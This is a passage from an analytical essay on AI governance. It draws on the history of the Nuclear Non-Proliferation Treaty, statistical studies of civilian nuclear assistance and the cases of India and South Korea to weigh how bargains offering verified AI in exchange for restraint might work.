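The IAEA's promotional work also served purposes other than rewarding restraint. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, writes that Eisenhower wanted to make nuclear development respectable despite its risks, draw public attention away from weapons and shape the emerging world order. She also disputes the common claim that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, whereas AI has none. She points out that most proliferation crises were arguments about where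 the line lay. States had to negotiate it, and they adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable ones. That makes AI's blurred boundaries less unusual than they seem, though the nuclear negotiators knew which materials a bomb required.

### From a ban on spread to a wider treaty

Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a set of teaching materials, traces the NPT to a narrower proposal, the Irish Resolution, a UN initiative of the late 1950s against the further spread of nuclear weapons. Its supporters feared that more nuclear-armed states would mean more ways for a local war to draw in the superpowers. On this view, a country that renounced the bomb already gained something valuable, because its neighbours renounced it too. The demand that the superpowers end their own arms race came from a different concern, and the two concerns have been in tension within the treaty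 ever since.

China's first nuclear test, in 1964, made nonproliferation urgent for the United States and the Soviet Union. The main talks took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee. An internal US State Department history lists its members as five NATO countries, five Warsaw Pact countries and eight non-aligned ones, among them India, Mexico, Sweden and Egypt. France had a seat but refused to take it.

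Shaker's (2016) history of the negotiations dates the first American draft to August 1965 and the first Soviet draft to the following month. Both dealt with the spread of weapons. On 24 August 1967 the two governments put forward identical texts with eight articles. By then the texts recognised a right to peaceful nuclear energy, but they still did not oblige anyone to help others exercise it. They mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. The governments left the article on safeguards blank because they had not yet agreed on its wording.

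Mexico proposed the most important changes that September. A US State Department telegram from Geneva records Mexico's version of Article IV, under which parties able to contribute to peaceful nuclear energy in other countries "have the duty" to do so "according to their ability". In the final treaty, these parties "shall also co-operate in contributing", which is a vaguer obligation.

The non-nuclear states did better on what the exchange would cover. Mexico had asked for scientific and technological information, and a revised text that Washington cabled to its NATO mission, now in the National Security Archive, covered only that. The final treaty adds equipment and materials.

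Mexico also wrote the first draft of the disarmament article, and Sweden strengthened it by adding an explicit reference to nuclear disarmament. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, a collection of declassified documents, concludes that Article VI would not have existed without pressure from countries without nuclear weapons. But the superpowers refused to let those countries make their own promises conditional on disarmament. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT*, American and Soviet negotiators feared that tying disarmament to non-proliferation would block progress on both, and they rejected proposals for specific disarmament steps.

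By early 1968 the draft had eleven articles, including one on safeguards, and a delegate in Geneva welcomed the added length, according to the records of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (ENDC, 1968). Many governments were still worried about their access to civilian technology when the text reached the General Assembly that spring. In response, the sponsors revised the resolution commending the treaty. United Nations records show that they added a statement that signatories would "be able to acquire" fissile material for peaceful purposes. The statement is in the resolution's preamble and does not bind anyone to sell the material. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and more than 50 other countries signed the treaty on 1 July 1968, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008).

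### Commitments that are hard to break

The drafters protected the benefits in Article III as well as Article IV. Article III requires inspectors to "avoid hampering" economic and technological development, which matters to a country that fears inspection will expose commercial secrets or delay its reactors. A state considering an AI agreement would probably want a similar clause to protect its software companies.

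Article IV sets no amounts or dates for the help it promises, so a supplier that refuses one customer can point to its help for another. It would therefore be difficult to show that any supplier had broken the promise.

The article also leaves open which technologies the right to peaceful use includes, as it does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. Iran relies on this right to defend its enrichment programme. *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), a forum on new historical research, helps explain the gap. In the late 1960s British officials worried that the gas centrifuge would let a technologically weak country enrich uranium secretly, perhaps "in a garage or cellar", and considered whether the emerging treaty would need revision. American officials overestimated how hard centrifuges were to build and preferred to rely on secrecy.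 They thought the danger too small to justify a quarrel with non-nuclear states over further limits on civilian technology. India's nuclear test in 1974 changed their minds, and the main exporters then set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate restrictions outside the treaty.

AI negotiators would probably make a similar mistake, because they too would have to judge which harmless-looking techniques might later become dangerous. Correcting it could be hard. Under Article VIII of the NPT, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's governing board. Even then, it binds only the countries that ratify it.

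Article VI calls for an end to the arms race "at an early date", but the duty is only to negotiate. A state could negotiate for decades without success and still argue that it had complied, though it would have more trouble defending a refusal to negotiate.

### Did the offer of technology buy signatures?

Textbooks usually present the NPT as a grand bargain. The political scientist Dane Swango disputed the part about reactors in a 2014 article, which Gavin and colleagues discuss. He argued that the United States conceded little in Article IV, because it was already helping other countries with nuclear energy. After 1968 it continued to decide whom to help according to its broader interests, and a country did not need to sign the treaty to get a reactor.

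Swango also pointed out that the offer appealed most to countries with no nuclear industry, which were in no position to make weapons soon. US officials worried mainly about states with advanced industries, which could build a bomb within years. These states already had much of the civilian technology, and some hoped to export it, so they gained little from a promise to share it and might even lose a commercial advantage.

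In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) reply that the promise was essential to getting the treaty accepted. By the end of 1966 the superpowers had agreed on a ban on spreading nuclear weapons, but other governments objected that it would permanently divide the world into countries that had them and countries that didn't. US intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of these governments could make a bomb within a decade. The objectors insisted on guaranteed access to civilian technology, and the superpowers revised the text. Swango himself accepts that non-aligned states and American and Soviet allies demanded something in exchange for joining.

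Swango makes a good case that Article IV did not change what the United States supplied, but Stafford and Trager also argue convincingly that the treaty would have looked different without it, and perhaps attracted fewer signatures. Both can be right, because a country that already receives help may still value a legal claim against losing it. The drafting record cannot show how many countries would have refused to sign without Article IV, since governments often ask for more than they need. British negotiators spent much more effort on nuclear sharing within NATO and on safeguards than on peaceful uses or disarmament.

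The link between membership and supply tightened later. In *Supply to Deny*, cited by Stafford and Trager, Gibbons finds that most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements after India's test exposed the risks of unconditional help. She argues that this requirement persuaded some countries to join the NPT. So the trade that textbooks attribute to 1968 describes later supplier policy better than it describes American policy when the treaty opened.

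Many recipients resented the change. A 2011 post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk explains that non-aligned countries regard the Nuclear Suppliers Group as an illegitimate cartel, whose rules restrict civilian trade more than the NPT does. The post's author agrees that the treaty was a bargain and that suppliers have since tightened its terms. O'Keefe and Belfield would avoid some of this trouble by making access to chips conditional from the start, though that gives reluctant states less reason to sign.

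### Protection, pressure and neighbours' promises

Civilian technology was only part of what kept countries from seeking the bomb. The United States also promised to defend its allies with its own nuclear weapons if necessary, an arrangement known as the nuclear umbrella, and threatened some governments with sanctions. Gavin notes that the umbrella required the protector to have more nuclear forces. The United States was therefore promising to negotiate disarmament while offering its allies protection that depended on its arsenal.

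Countries outside the alliances got much less. *Into the bargain*, a dissertation on the treaty's origins, finds that the Vietnam War made the United States reluctant to give them the nuclear guarantees they had requested. Instead, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union announced in 1968 that they would act through the UN Security Council if a nuclear power attacked or threatened a non-nuclear member of the treaty. Since each of the three had a veto there, the pledge offered little protection to a country that feared one of them.

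The superpowers also made concessions to each other. The Soviet Union strongly opposed plans for a NATO nuclear force that would have included West Germany, and President Lyndon Johnson gave them up. Vaynman, one of the scholars in Gavin's forum, describes cooperation between the two rivals as central to creating and maintaining the regime. Each could pressure its own allies, and neither wanted those allies to have independent arsenals.

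The promises of other non-nuclear states were also a large part of the treaty's appeal. Roberts writes that the superpowers persuaded these countries that limiting the spread of weapons was in their own interest. A government might well accept inspection if that meant its regional rival accepted it too.

All these inducements operated at once, so we cannot tell from the record how much any one of them mattered. The record does suggest that verified AI would have to be remarkably useful to persuade countries to accept restraint without other inducements. Mutual restraint between rivals may carry over to AI fairly well, because an unsafe general agent could harm its owner's neighbours. Protection is harder to carry over, because nobody yet knows how one country could reliably defend another against attacks by advanced AI.

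### The five that kept their weapons

According to *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the NPT, the treaty also gave the five recognised nuclear powers legitimacy under international law in exchange for a promise to work towards eliminating their arsenals. Other states could no longer legally join them, however advanced their industries became.

India found the treaty unacceptable and stayed out. *NPT@50*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, quotes an Indian diplomat's note of April 1968 on the objections his government would raise in public. These were that the treaty would not stop existing nuclear powers from building more weapons, lacked a purposeful link to disarmament, and would hamper peaceful uses of nuclear energy by countries without the bomb.

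The first objection proved correct for a long time. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) puts the combined American and Soviet total at nearly 38,000 warheads in 1970 and more than 62,000 in 1985. The total had fallen to about 26,000 by 2005, mainly because of agreements between the two governments and the end of the Cold War.

Non-nuclear states had one chance to use their leverage, in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended and a majority of members could extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. They could have offered another limited term and made the next renewal depend on progress in disarmament. Instead, the United States won indefinite extension, in a campaign that *A subtle call to greatness* treats as a successful effort to take control of the regime. The less advanced party in an AI race would have good reason to insist on a renewable term.

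The dispute was still unresolved when the members met in New York in April and May 2026. The immediate obstacle was Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected that the final draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on strengthening the review process.

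But Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear powers had already worked together to weaken the disarmament section by removing passages that would have committed them to specific steps. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deletions included references to the urgency of disarmament, a successor to the expired New START treaty between the United States and Russia, and a halt to producing fissile material. The deletions also included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean keeping nuclear weapons indefinitely.

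They agreed much less about who should negotiate. The United States wanted talks among all five and criticised China's growing arsenal. China replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its special responsibility onto others. An AI leader and its nearest rival could easily have the same argument, with the leader asking both sides to stop and the rival asking the leader to go first.

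Kimball (2026) argues in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be meeting its disarmament obligations. Since New START expired in February, there have been no agreed limits on the American and Russian arsenals for the first time since 1972. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers after the conference not to assume that others would keep their promises regardless. Yet the treaty still has 191 parties, and the non-nuclear members have kept their side for decades without getting much disarmament in return. Most of them evidently have other reasons to stay, but an AI leader would be taking a risk if it counted on the same patience from a rival that was close to overtaking it.

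### Whether the leaders would bind themselves

The NPT's central restraint applies to countries that did not have nuclear weapons. That makes it a reasonable model for Justen's offer, under which the United States would keep its lead. MIRI's draft and Plan A would instead bind the strongest powers, the United States and China, to a kind of restraint that the nuclear bargain never secured.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. They add that the great powers have not accepted monitoring as intrusive as the IAEA's. In their view, the only multilateral approach to such technologies with a strong precedent is preventing others from getting them, combined with norms on their use.

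Some apparent exceptions fit their claim. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, when both had nuclear weapons for deterrence, and the Soviet Union secretly continued its biological programme anyway. A treaty that same year limited missile defences but left both countries their offensive missiles. Later treaties cut the number of warheads and let each side inspect the other's missile bases, but neither country gave up nuclear weapons. Still, the history of powerful new military technologies is short, and it is easier to recognise a "ready substitute" after states have given something up than before. The lack of a precedent is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove such an agreement impossible.

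The most serious attempt to bind the nuclear leader was the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards. The Americans would surrender their weapons once the controls were working. According to the Arms Control Association, the Soviet Union wanted every American weapon destroyed first and a less intrusive authority afterwards. The United States refused. During the talks, it also passed the Atomic Energy Act, which made its nuclear programme secret and effectively banned the release of sensitive data, even on industrial uses. Eisenhower offered to share the industrial uses seven years later.

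The plan resembled an AI bargain that includes the leading countries more than the NPT does, and it failed because the two sides disagreed about which should give up its advantage first. AI negotiators might find that problem slightly easier. Nobody yet has an arsenal of superintelligent systems to destroy, so the United States and China could in principle stop development at the same time. But that would preserve whatever lead one country had that day, and the other would probably want compensation.

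Emery-Xu and colleagues think an international monopoly, in which one body controls the most advanced AI, deserves another look. It would need less intrusive monitoring than a system of limits on every country, though states would have to surrender some sovereignty. They think it is too early to say whether a monopoly, non-proliferation or verified limits would be most feasible.

More hopefully, their point about substitutes also suggests that verified AI might itself be the substitute that makes restraint acceptable, if it could do most of what governments want from unverified general agents. Military planners would probably demand far better performance than Dalrymple's model requires, because a useful system can still lose to a rival's better one.

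## What statistical studies of nuclear assistance found

Political scientists have used statistics to study how much civilian nuclear help mattered. For each country and year, they record what nuclear help the country had received and whether it sought or obtained weapons, and then they look for patterns.

The studies' results appear to conflict, partly because people often confuse whether assistance makes a country better able to build weapons with whether the offer of assistance persuades a country to promise that it won't. Both could be true. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten countries in a hundred would seek the bomb without help and three of them would succeed. Assistance persuades four of the ten to drop the idea, but raises the success rate of the other six from 30 to 50 per cent. Three countries still get the bomb, so anyone who looked only at the final count would conclude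 that assistance made no difference, when it had two large and opposite effects.

### Civilian help in general

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to end up with a weapon, especially if they also faced security threats. This result is uncomfortable for supporters of the peaceful-use bargain. Fuhrmann examined over 2,000 agreements, dating from 1950 to 2000, in which two countries arranged to work together on civilian nuclear technology. The pattern held even for help that suppliers often regard as innocuous, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor.

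Peaceful nuclear assistance probably encourages proliferation by making a weapons programme cheaper to start. A country that already has trained engineers and working laboratories needs to spend less than one that begins with nothing, so a smaller threat may be enough to make it seek the bomb. Fuhrmann's 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, develops this argument with cases such as American aid to Iran and Soviet aid to Libya. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, the book concludes that countries receiving more peaceful assistance are on average more likely to pursue and acquire the bomb.

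But an agreement is only a rough measure of help. Miller points out in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data, including Denmark, Ireland and New Zealand, signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. Fuhrmann's results are therefore better evidence about countries that sign agreements than about the effect of any particular technology.

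Gartzke and Kroenig explain that countries can also get nuclear technology from sources other than nuclear-capable states, which is why Brown and Kaplow examined the IAEA's technical cooperation programme in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). According to Miller, they found that countries that received agency aid with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. The fuel cycle runs from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel, and can include enrichment and reprocessing. The finding is awkward for the agency, which is supposed to deliver the bargain's benefits safely, but it does not apply to the agency's work on cancer treatment or crops.

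### Help with the most dangerous technology

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a much narrower kind of help, which he called sensitive assistance. He counted a country as a recipient if another state helped it design or build a weapon, gave it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. Help with reactors, uranium mining or scientific exchanges did not count. He identified twelve countries that received sensitive assistance between 1945 and 2000, starting with China, which got Soviet help in 1958. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in those years, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance.

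Kroenig then estimated the risk that a country without nuclear weapons would acquire them in a given year. His data covered 156 countries, and he adjusted for wealth, industry, military rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade. The risk was about eight times as high for countries that had received sensitive assistance. When he repeated the analysis for the 18 countries that had a weapons programme at some point, the risk was a little over four times as high. The second figure is better evidence about whether assistance made countries more able to build weapons, because all 18 had already decided to try.

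Neither figure is precise. Kroenig's standard error for the first allows for anything from about twice the risk to 28 times. If he left out any two of China, Israel and Pakistan, the result was no longer statistically significant. He reasonably replies that this is unsurprising, since only one positive case would remain, but it means that the estimate depends on three countries. Classifying countries as recipients also required judgement. Egypt is on the list because of French help with reprocessing in 1980, although Kroenig elsewhere presents it as a country that looked for a supplier for decades and was turned away.

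A country's own industry mattered more than foreign help. Countries that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had roughly thirty times the proliferation risk of countries that did not meet both conditions.

The result most favourable to the nuclear bargain is in one of Kroenig's endnotes. He tested whether foreign help in building a research or power reactor also led to weapons. In every version of the analysis, countries that received this help were less likely to acquire weapons, though the difference was statistically significant only in some. Kroenig suggested that the NPT's grand bargain might be working, with countries giving up the option of a bomb in exchange for help with research and energy.

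This contradicts Fuhrmann, who found that even reactors raised the risk. Kroenig and three other scholars responded to Fuhrmann's article in the journal that published it, in an exchange that also includes Fuhrmann (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*). Fuhrmann measured assistance by agreements, while Kroenig recorded only whether a country had ever had foreign help in building a reactor. But a deeper difficulty affects both studies.

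### Why recipients are not like other countries

Unlike drugs in a randomized trial, nuclear assistance is not assigned at random, so studies of its effects face a selection problem. Governments that already want weapons may look harder for nuclear help, so recipients could build more bombs than other countries even if the help were useless.

In an invented example, twenty of a hundred countries privately want the bomb. Eight of those twenty will start a weapons programme whether or not anyone helps them, and none of the other eighty countries will, so assistance has no effect on whether a country starts one. But the countries that want the bomb ask for help more eagerly, so fifteen of the twenty receive it, compared with twenty of the eighty that don't.

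| Invented example | Received help | Received no help |
|---|---|---|
| Want the bomb | 15 countries, 6 start a programme | 5 countries, 2 start a programme |
| Do not want it | 20 countries, none start | 60 countries, none start |
| Share that start a programme | 6 of 35 (17 per cent) | 2 of 65 (3 per cent) |

Among countries that want the bomb, 40 per cent start a weapons programme whether or not they receive nuclear assistance. If we ignore differences in ambition, recipients misleadingly look more than five times as likely as other countries to start one.

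Selection can also make assistance appear to prevent proliferation when it has no effect. Suppose suspicious suppliers turn away most of the ambitious countries, so that only five of those twenty get help, while sixty of the other eighty do. Then 3 per cent of recipients start a programme, compared with 17 per cent of the rest.

Both kinds of selection probably happened. In a separate study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that suppliers used civilian aid to strengthen their allies, support fellow democracies and court the enemies of their enemies. Countries in the last group had a reason to want the bomb because they had an enemy. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* likewise found that suppliers' strategic position best explains who provides sensitive assistance. But suppliers also became more selective after India's nuclear test in 1974. Some of Fuhrmann's result could therefore be due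 to buyers who already wanted the bomb, and some of Kroenig's result on reactors could be due to suppliers' caution.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing recipients with otherwise similar countries. Kroenig matched countries that received sensitive assistance with countries that did not but had comparable wealth, rivalries, alliances and politics. The estimated effect grew, with recipients facing about thirteen times the risk. But he could match countries only on measured factors, and there is no yearly record of how badly each government wanted a bomb. The problem is particularly severe for sensitive assistance, because a government that asks for a weapon design very likely already wants a bomb.

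### Power stations and weapons programmes

Miller avoided some of these difficulties by asking whether countries with a power reactor running or under construction went on to seek weapons. He counted a country as seeking weapons once it took an important step towards them, such as making a cabinet-level decision or developing equipment with no other use. Twenty-eight countries had nuclear energy programmes and never sought weapons between 1945 and 2009. Some of them, including Japan and Ukraine, had good reason to feel threatened.

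Seventeen countries sought nuclear weapons between 1954, when the first power reactor was connected to a grid, and 2009. Ten of them had a nuclear energy programme at some point while they were seeking weapons, but in five of the ten, including France and South Korea, the weapons programme came first. Only Argentina had a power reactor in operation before it began seeking weapons, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb.

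Miller's main statistical analysis covers 1954 to 2000. In an average year, 0.51 per cent of countries with a power reactor running or under construction started a weapons programme, against 0.20 per cent of other countries. This difference is based on few cases, about four starts in the first group and eleven in the much larger second group. If we count only reactors already in operation, the rate is lower for countries with reactors (0.17 per cent) than for those without (0.25 per cent).

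Rich industrial countries are also more likely to build reactors and better able to build bombs. After Miller adjusted for wealth and industry, having a reactor running or under construction was associated with 40 per cent higher odds of seeking weapons, but he could not distinguish this from no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven in the same analysis. In seven of the nine versions he ran, energy programmes were associated with a lower risk, but the association was not statistically significant in any of the nine.

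Miller left NPT membership out of his main analysis. If building reactors leads a country to join the treaty, and membership then restrains it, adjusting for membership would hide part of the reactors' effect. His conclusion stayed the same when he added membership as a check.

Miller acknowledges that he could easily have missed a moderate effect because there were so few weapons programmes to study. His data count against the strong effect that many analysts had expected. They are less informative about whether energy programmes help a country to finish a bomb. Four of the nine countries that had an energy programme while seeking weapons succeeded, compared with three of the eight that had none. North Korea is hard to classify because foreign firms started building a power reactor there and then stopped. Counting it as having an energy programme changes the figures to five of ten and two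 of seven.

Small changes like this matter throughout the field. Miller notes that researchers have reported more than thirty statistically significant predictors of proliferation, more than the number of weapons programmes in his study. Some of those correlations probably arose by chance.

### Why reactors might restrain a country

A power reactor increases a country's technical ability, so Miller had to explain why it did not lead to more weapons programmes. He suggests that reactors give intelligence agencies more to watch, because their owners buy equipment abroad, employ foreign contractors and usually admit inspectors. He used 60 declassified American assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. The assessments underestimated the weapons programme 15 per cent of the time if the country had a power reactor running or under construction, and 52 per cent of the time if it did not.

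Yet the Americans were no better at judging countries with reactors correctly. They tended to overestimate instead, doing so 48 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for other countries. Attention produced false alarms as well as earlier warnings. A country that accepted AI technology under supervision might also have reason to fear false accusations, particularly if it could lose access because of one.

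The second restraint is dependence on foreign suppliers. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country that relied on imported fuel for its electricity had a lot to lose from sanctions. Among countries seeking weapons, those with nuclear energy programmes also faced American sanctions more often, in 29 per cent of years against 9 per cent for the others.

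These explanations are plausible, and together they could account for much of the disagreement with Fuhrmann. Training and a small research reactor give a country knowledge without making its power supply depend on anyone, whereas a power programme also makes it depend on suppliers who can cut off their support. But the explanations don't easily account for Kroenig's result, which counted research and power reactors together and still showed no increase in risk.

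Miller's result could also reflect which governments chose nuclear power. He points out that a government determined to build a bomb may do better to avoid nuclear power and hide a small enrichment plant instead. If the most determined governments did that, power reactors would look safer than they are. Miller also attributes the weak link between reactors and bombs largely to governments that feared reactors would lead to bombs and therefore insisted on inspections and controls. His findings are evidence about reactors supplied under those controls, and we cannot assume that the technology would have been equally safe without them.

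### Whether the offer won promises

The evidence so far concerns what countries did after they received help. It is harder to tell whether the offer of help made them promise restraint, because a database of signed agreements omits countries that turned down help and does not show which recipients would have renounced weapons anyway.

Gibbons's *Supply to Deny* addresses this question more directly than the other studies because it tries to explain why countries join nonproliferation agreements. Her finding that supplier requirements persuaded some countries to join the NPT is compatible with Fuhrmann's, since a country could sign to get a reactor and become more capable of making weapons as a result. Her finding also faces a selection problem, because a government that had already decided against the bomb would find it easy to sign and would be an attractive customer. The stricter supply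 conditions after 1974 partly address this problem, because they changed what countries had to do to get help without necessarily changing how much they wanted weapons.

In every analysis he ran, Kroenig found that NPT members were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. No country acquired its first nuclear weapon while it was a member between 1945 and 2000. That record is limited evidence of the treaty's effect, because six of the nine countries that acquired weapons did so before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. The other three, India, South Africa and Pakistan, had not joined when they built theirs, and a government that plans to build a bomb has an obvious reason not to join. Some members, including Iraq, Libya and North Korea, sought weapons but had not obtained them by 2000. The treaty may well have slowed them down, but comparing members with non-members cannot show by how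 much.

The rules for suppliers also changed during the period. Miller records that in 1978 the United States began requiring safeguards at all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those built without American help. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did the same in 1992. Averages for the second half of the century therefore combine help given on fairly loose terms with help given on strict ones. The AI bargain would offer help only on strict terms, so the ideal study would estimate the effect of such help separately, but that would leave even fewer weapons programmes to analyse.

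### What applies to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that the type of assistance may matter more than the amount. Kroenig's results are the best evidence for this because he compared sensitive assistance and help with reactors using the same countries and years. Sensitive assistance was associated with a much higher risk of proliferation, and help with reactors with a lower one, if anything. A supplier of AI should therefore worry less about how many services it provides than about whether any of them would help the recipient build an unverified general agent. Providing access to a medical model that runs on the supplier's computers is very different from handing over the weights of a frontier model or teaching the skills needed to train one.

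Training people may be the hardest case. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace would help recipients build local expertise, which they would probably value more than a subscription they could lose. But Fuhrmann found that training scientists was among the kinds of help associated with weapons, and a supplier cannot take back what people have learned. Miller's work suggests offsetting this by also supplying something the recipient must keep getting from the supplier.

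The numbers do not transfer to AI, so they don't show that giving a country model weights makes it eight times as likely to build a dangerous agent. The studies concern a few dozen state-run programmes, most of which took years and needed large, conspicuous facilities. Yearly data suit that pace, but an AI company can train and release several models in a year. Researchers would also struggle to say who had "acquired" a general agent, since there is no equivalent of a nuclear test.

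Even the large effect of industrial capacity may not carry over to AI. The effect fits Swango's argument that the countries most able to build weapons had the least need of help with civilian technology. If the same is true of AI, the leading developers will need other reasons to hold back. But a country with little industry of its own may be able to download open weights and catch up much faster than any country in these studies did.

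## What the histories of four countries show

Declassified cables and diplomatic histories can sometimes show what a government was thinking when it accepted a reactor or gave up a bomb, which statistics can't. India, South Korea, Iran and the United Arab Emirates all received civilian nuclear technology in return for promises about how they would use it. India later built a nuclear explosive, while South Korea abandoned a weapons programme. Iran has twice come under attack, partly because of its enrichment plants. The Emirates run four power reactors on imported fuel.

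### India's "peaceful" explosion

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later named CIRUS, as development aid. According to Abraham and Ramana, India promised that the reactor and anything it produced would be "employed for peaceful purposes only". The United States supplied heavy water, which the reactor needed to sustain its chain reaction, in return for a similar promise. Both suppliers relied largely on India's word, and the National Security Archive describes the safeguards in the Canadian agreement as minimal. CIRUS started up in 1960. By 1966 India also had a plant at the same site for separating plutonium from spent fuel.

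India never joined the NPT, so it had not renounced nuclear explosives. By the late 1960s its officials insisted that "peaceful purposes" included explosions. This position was less unusual then than it sounds now, because the NPT itself offered its members the benefits of peaceful explosions. In late 1970 the State Department warned India that nobody could tell such an explosion from a weapons test, and that a test would be incompatible with the two countries' nuclear agreements. Pierre Trudeau, Canada's prime minister, told India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device.

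On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test peaceful, which let it claim it had kept its promise.

The reactor clearly made the test easier. American documents collected in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) partly explain why the prospect of losing foreign help did not prevent it. In February 1972, State Department analysts counted the loss of foreign assistance among India's reasons not to test, but thought its strongest incentive to test might be the status of a nuclear power. American diplomats in Delhi believed that outside pressure would achieve nothing, and their colleagues in Ottawa thought it would make a test more likely.

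Washington did not press hard either. In September 1972 an interagency group suggested ways to discourage a test, but its paper sat on the desk of Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. A State Department official had said that any punishment would depend on whether a test broke existing agreements, and India disputed that it would. Because suppliers never stated a clear penalty, India's case is weak evidence that they cannot deter a customer.

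Scholars still disagree about what India wanted. *The Imagined Arsenal* explains that some see a long-term strategy in the programme from the beginning, while others attribute the test mainly to domestic politics and foreign policy. George Perkovich, an authority on the programme, conjectures that support for building a device had solidified by late 1971, when India fought a war with Pakistan and the United States leaned towards Pakistan. Jacques Hymans suggests that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi may have been responding to Pakistan's decision in early 1972 to seek a bomb. Yet India did not make the basic decision to produce weapons until the 1980s. More reactors would have been a poor substitute for a test if India mostly wanted status, and might have helped less than a security guarantee if it feared its neighbours.

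India is also an exception to Kroenig's finding that countries that received foreign help building reactors were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons. It received none of the sensitive assistance he studied. But CIRUS was well suited to making plutonium, and India kept the spent fuel and could reprocess it at home. A supplier that considered CIRUS harmless because it was a research reactor would have missed this danger.

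### How the suppliers responded

Canada stopped sending reactor fuel and equipment after the test. According to the National Security Archive, India lost much of the foreign technical help that had sustained its civilian programme. But the Soviet Union, which wanted good relations with India, replaced Canada. It sold only technology under safeguards. Later, when American law made it difficult for the United States to keep fuelling India's power station at Tarapur, France took over.

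The main exporters realised they needed common rules. Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risks, describes their response in the magazine Asterisk. In 1974 a group of exporters published a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began as the London Club, then agreed on voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. The group included France, which had not yet joined the NPT, and urged restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology even to customers that accepted inspection.

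Robichaud concludes that weak early rules are no reason to despair, because governments can strengthen them after a warning. The nuclear record supports him, but the improvement was slow. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities until 1992, eighteen years after India's test. By then Pakistan had also learned to make a bomb. AI suppliers may have less time to correct a mistake.

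In 2008 the group exempted India from that requirement at the urging of the United States. India placed more of its civilian reactors under safeguards, but it kept its weapons, left its military facilities uninspected and stayed outside the NPT. Supporters of the exemption argued that some inspection was better than none. Critics replied that India was getting benefits meant for countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Countries that had renounced the bomb decades earlier had reason to agree with the critics, although India had gone 34 years without full access to nuclear trade.

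### South Korea's reactors and its alliance

South Korea signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 1956 and acquired an American research reactor under it. APLN's *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (2020), a brief from a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, traces the country's weapons effort to 1970, when President Nixon told South Korea's government he would begin withdrawing American troops. President Park Chung-hee decided the country needed nuclear weapons to protect itself from North Korea.

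Park Chung Hee authorised South Korea's nuclear weapons programme in late 1974, according to a declassified CIA report used in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. A secret report to Kissinger, published by the National Security Archive (2017), claimed that Park had told his scientists to build bombs by 1977. South Korea was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France to obtain the plutonium.

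Park depended on foreign suppliers far more than Indira Gandhi did. South Korea was building its first nuclear power station around an American reactor, and it badly wanted more reactors after the 1973 oil shock. It was also buying one from Canada, which wanted firmer promises after what India had just done with CIRUS. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, but Park did not drop the French deal. That June he told two American columnists that his country would have to develop a nuclear capability if the United States removed its nuclear umbrella.

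Washington then held up financing for a second American power reactor, Kori-2. Its ambassador, Richard Sneider, warned South Korean officials that they could lose American nuclear technology and loans over the French plant, and that the plant could harm the wider partnership, including on security. According to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*, the United States also needed help from both of the other suppliers. If France had insisted on the sale or Canada had offered its reactor without conditions, the American threats would have been much weaker.

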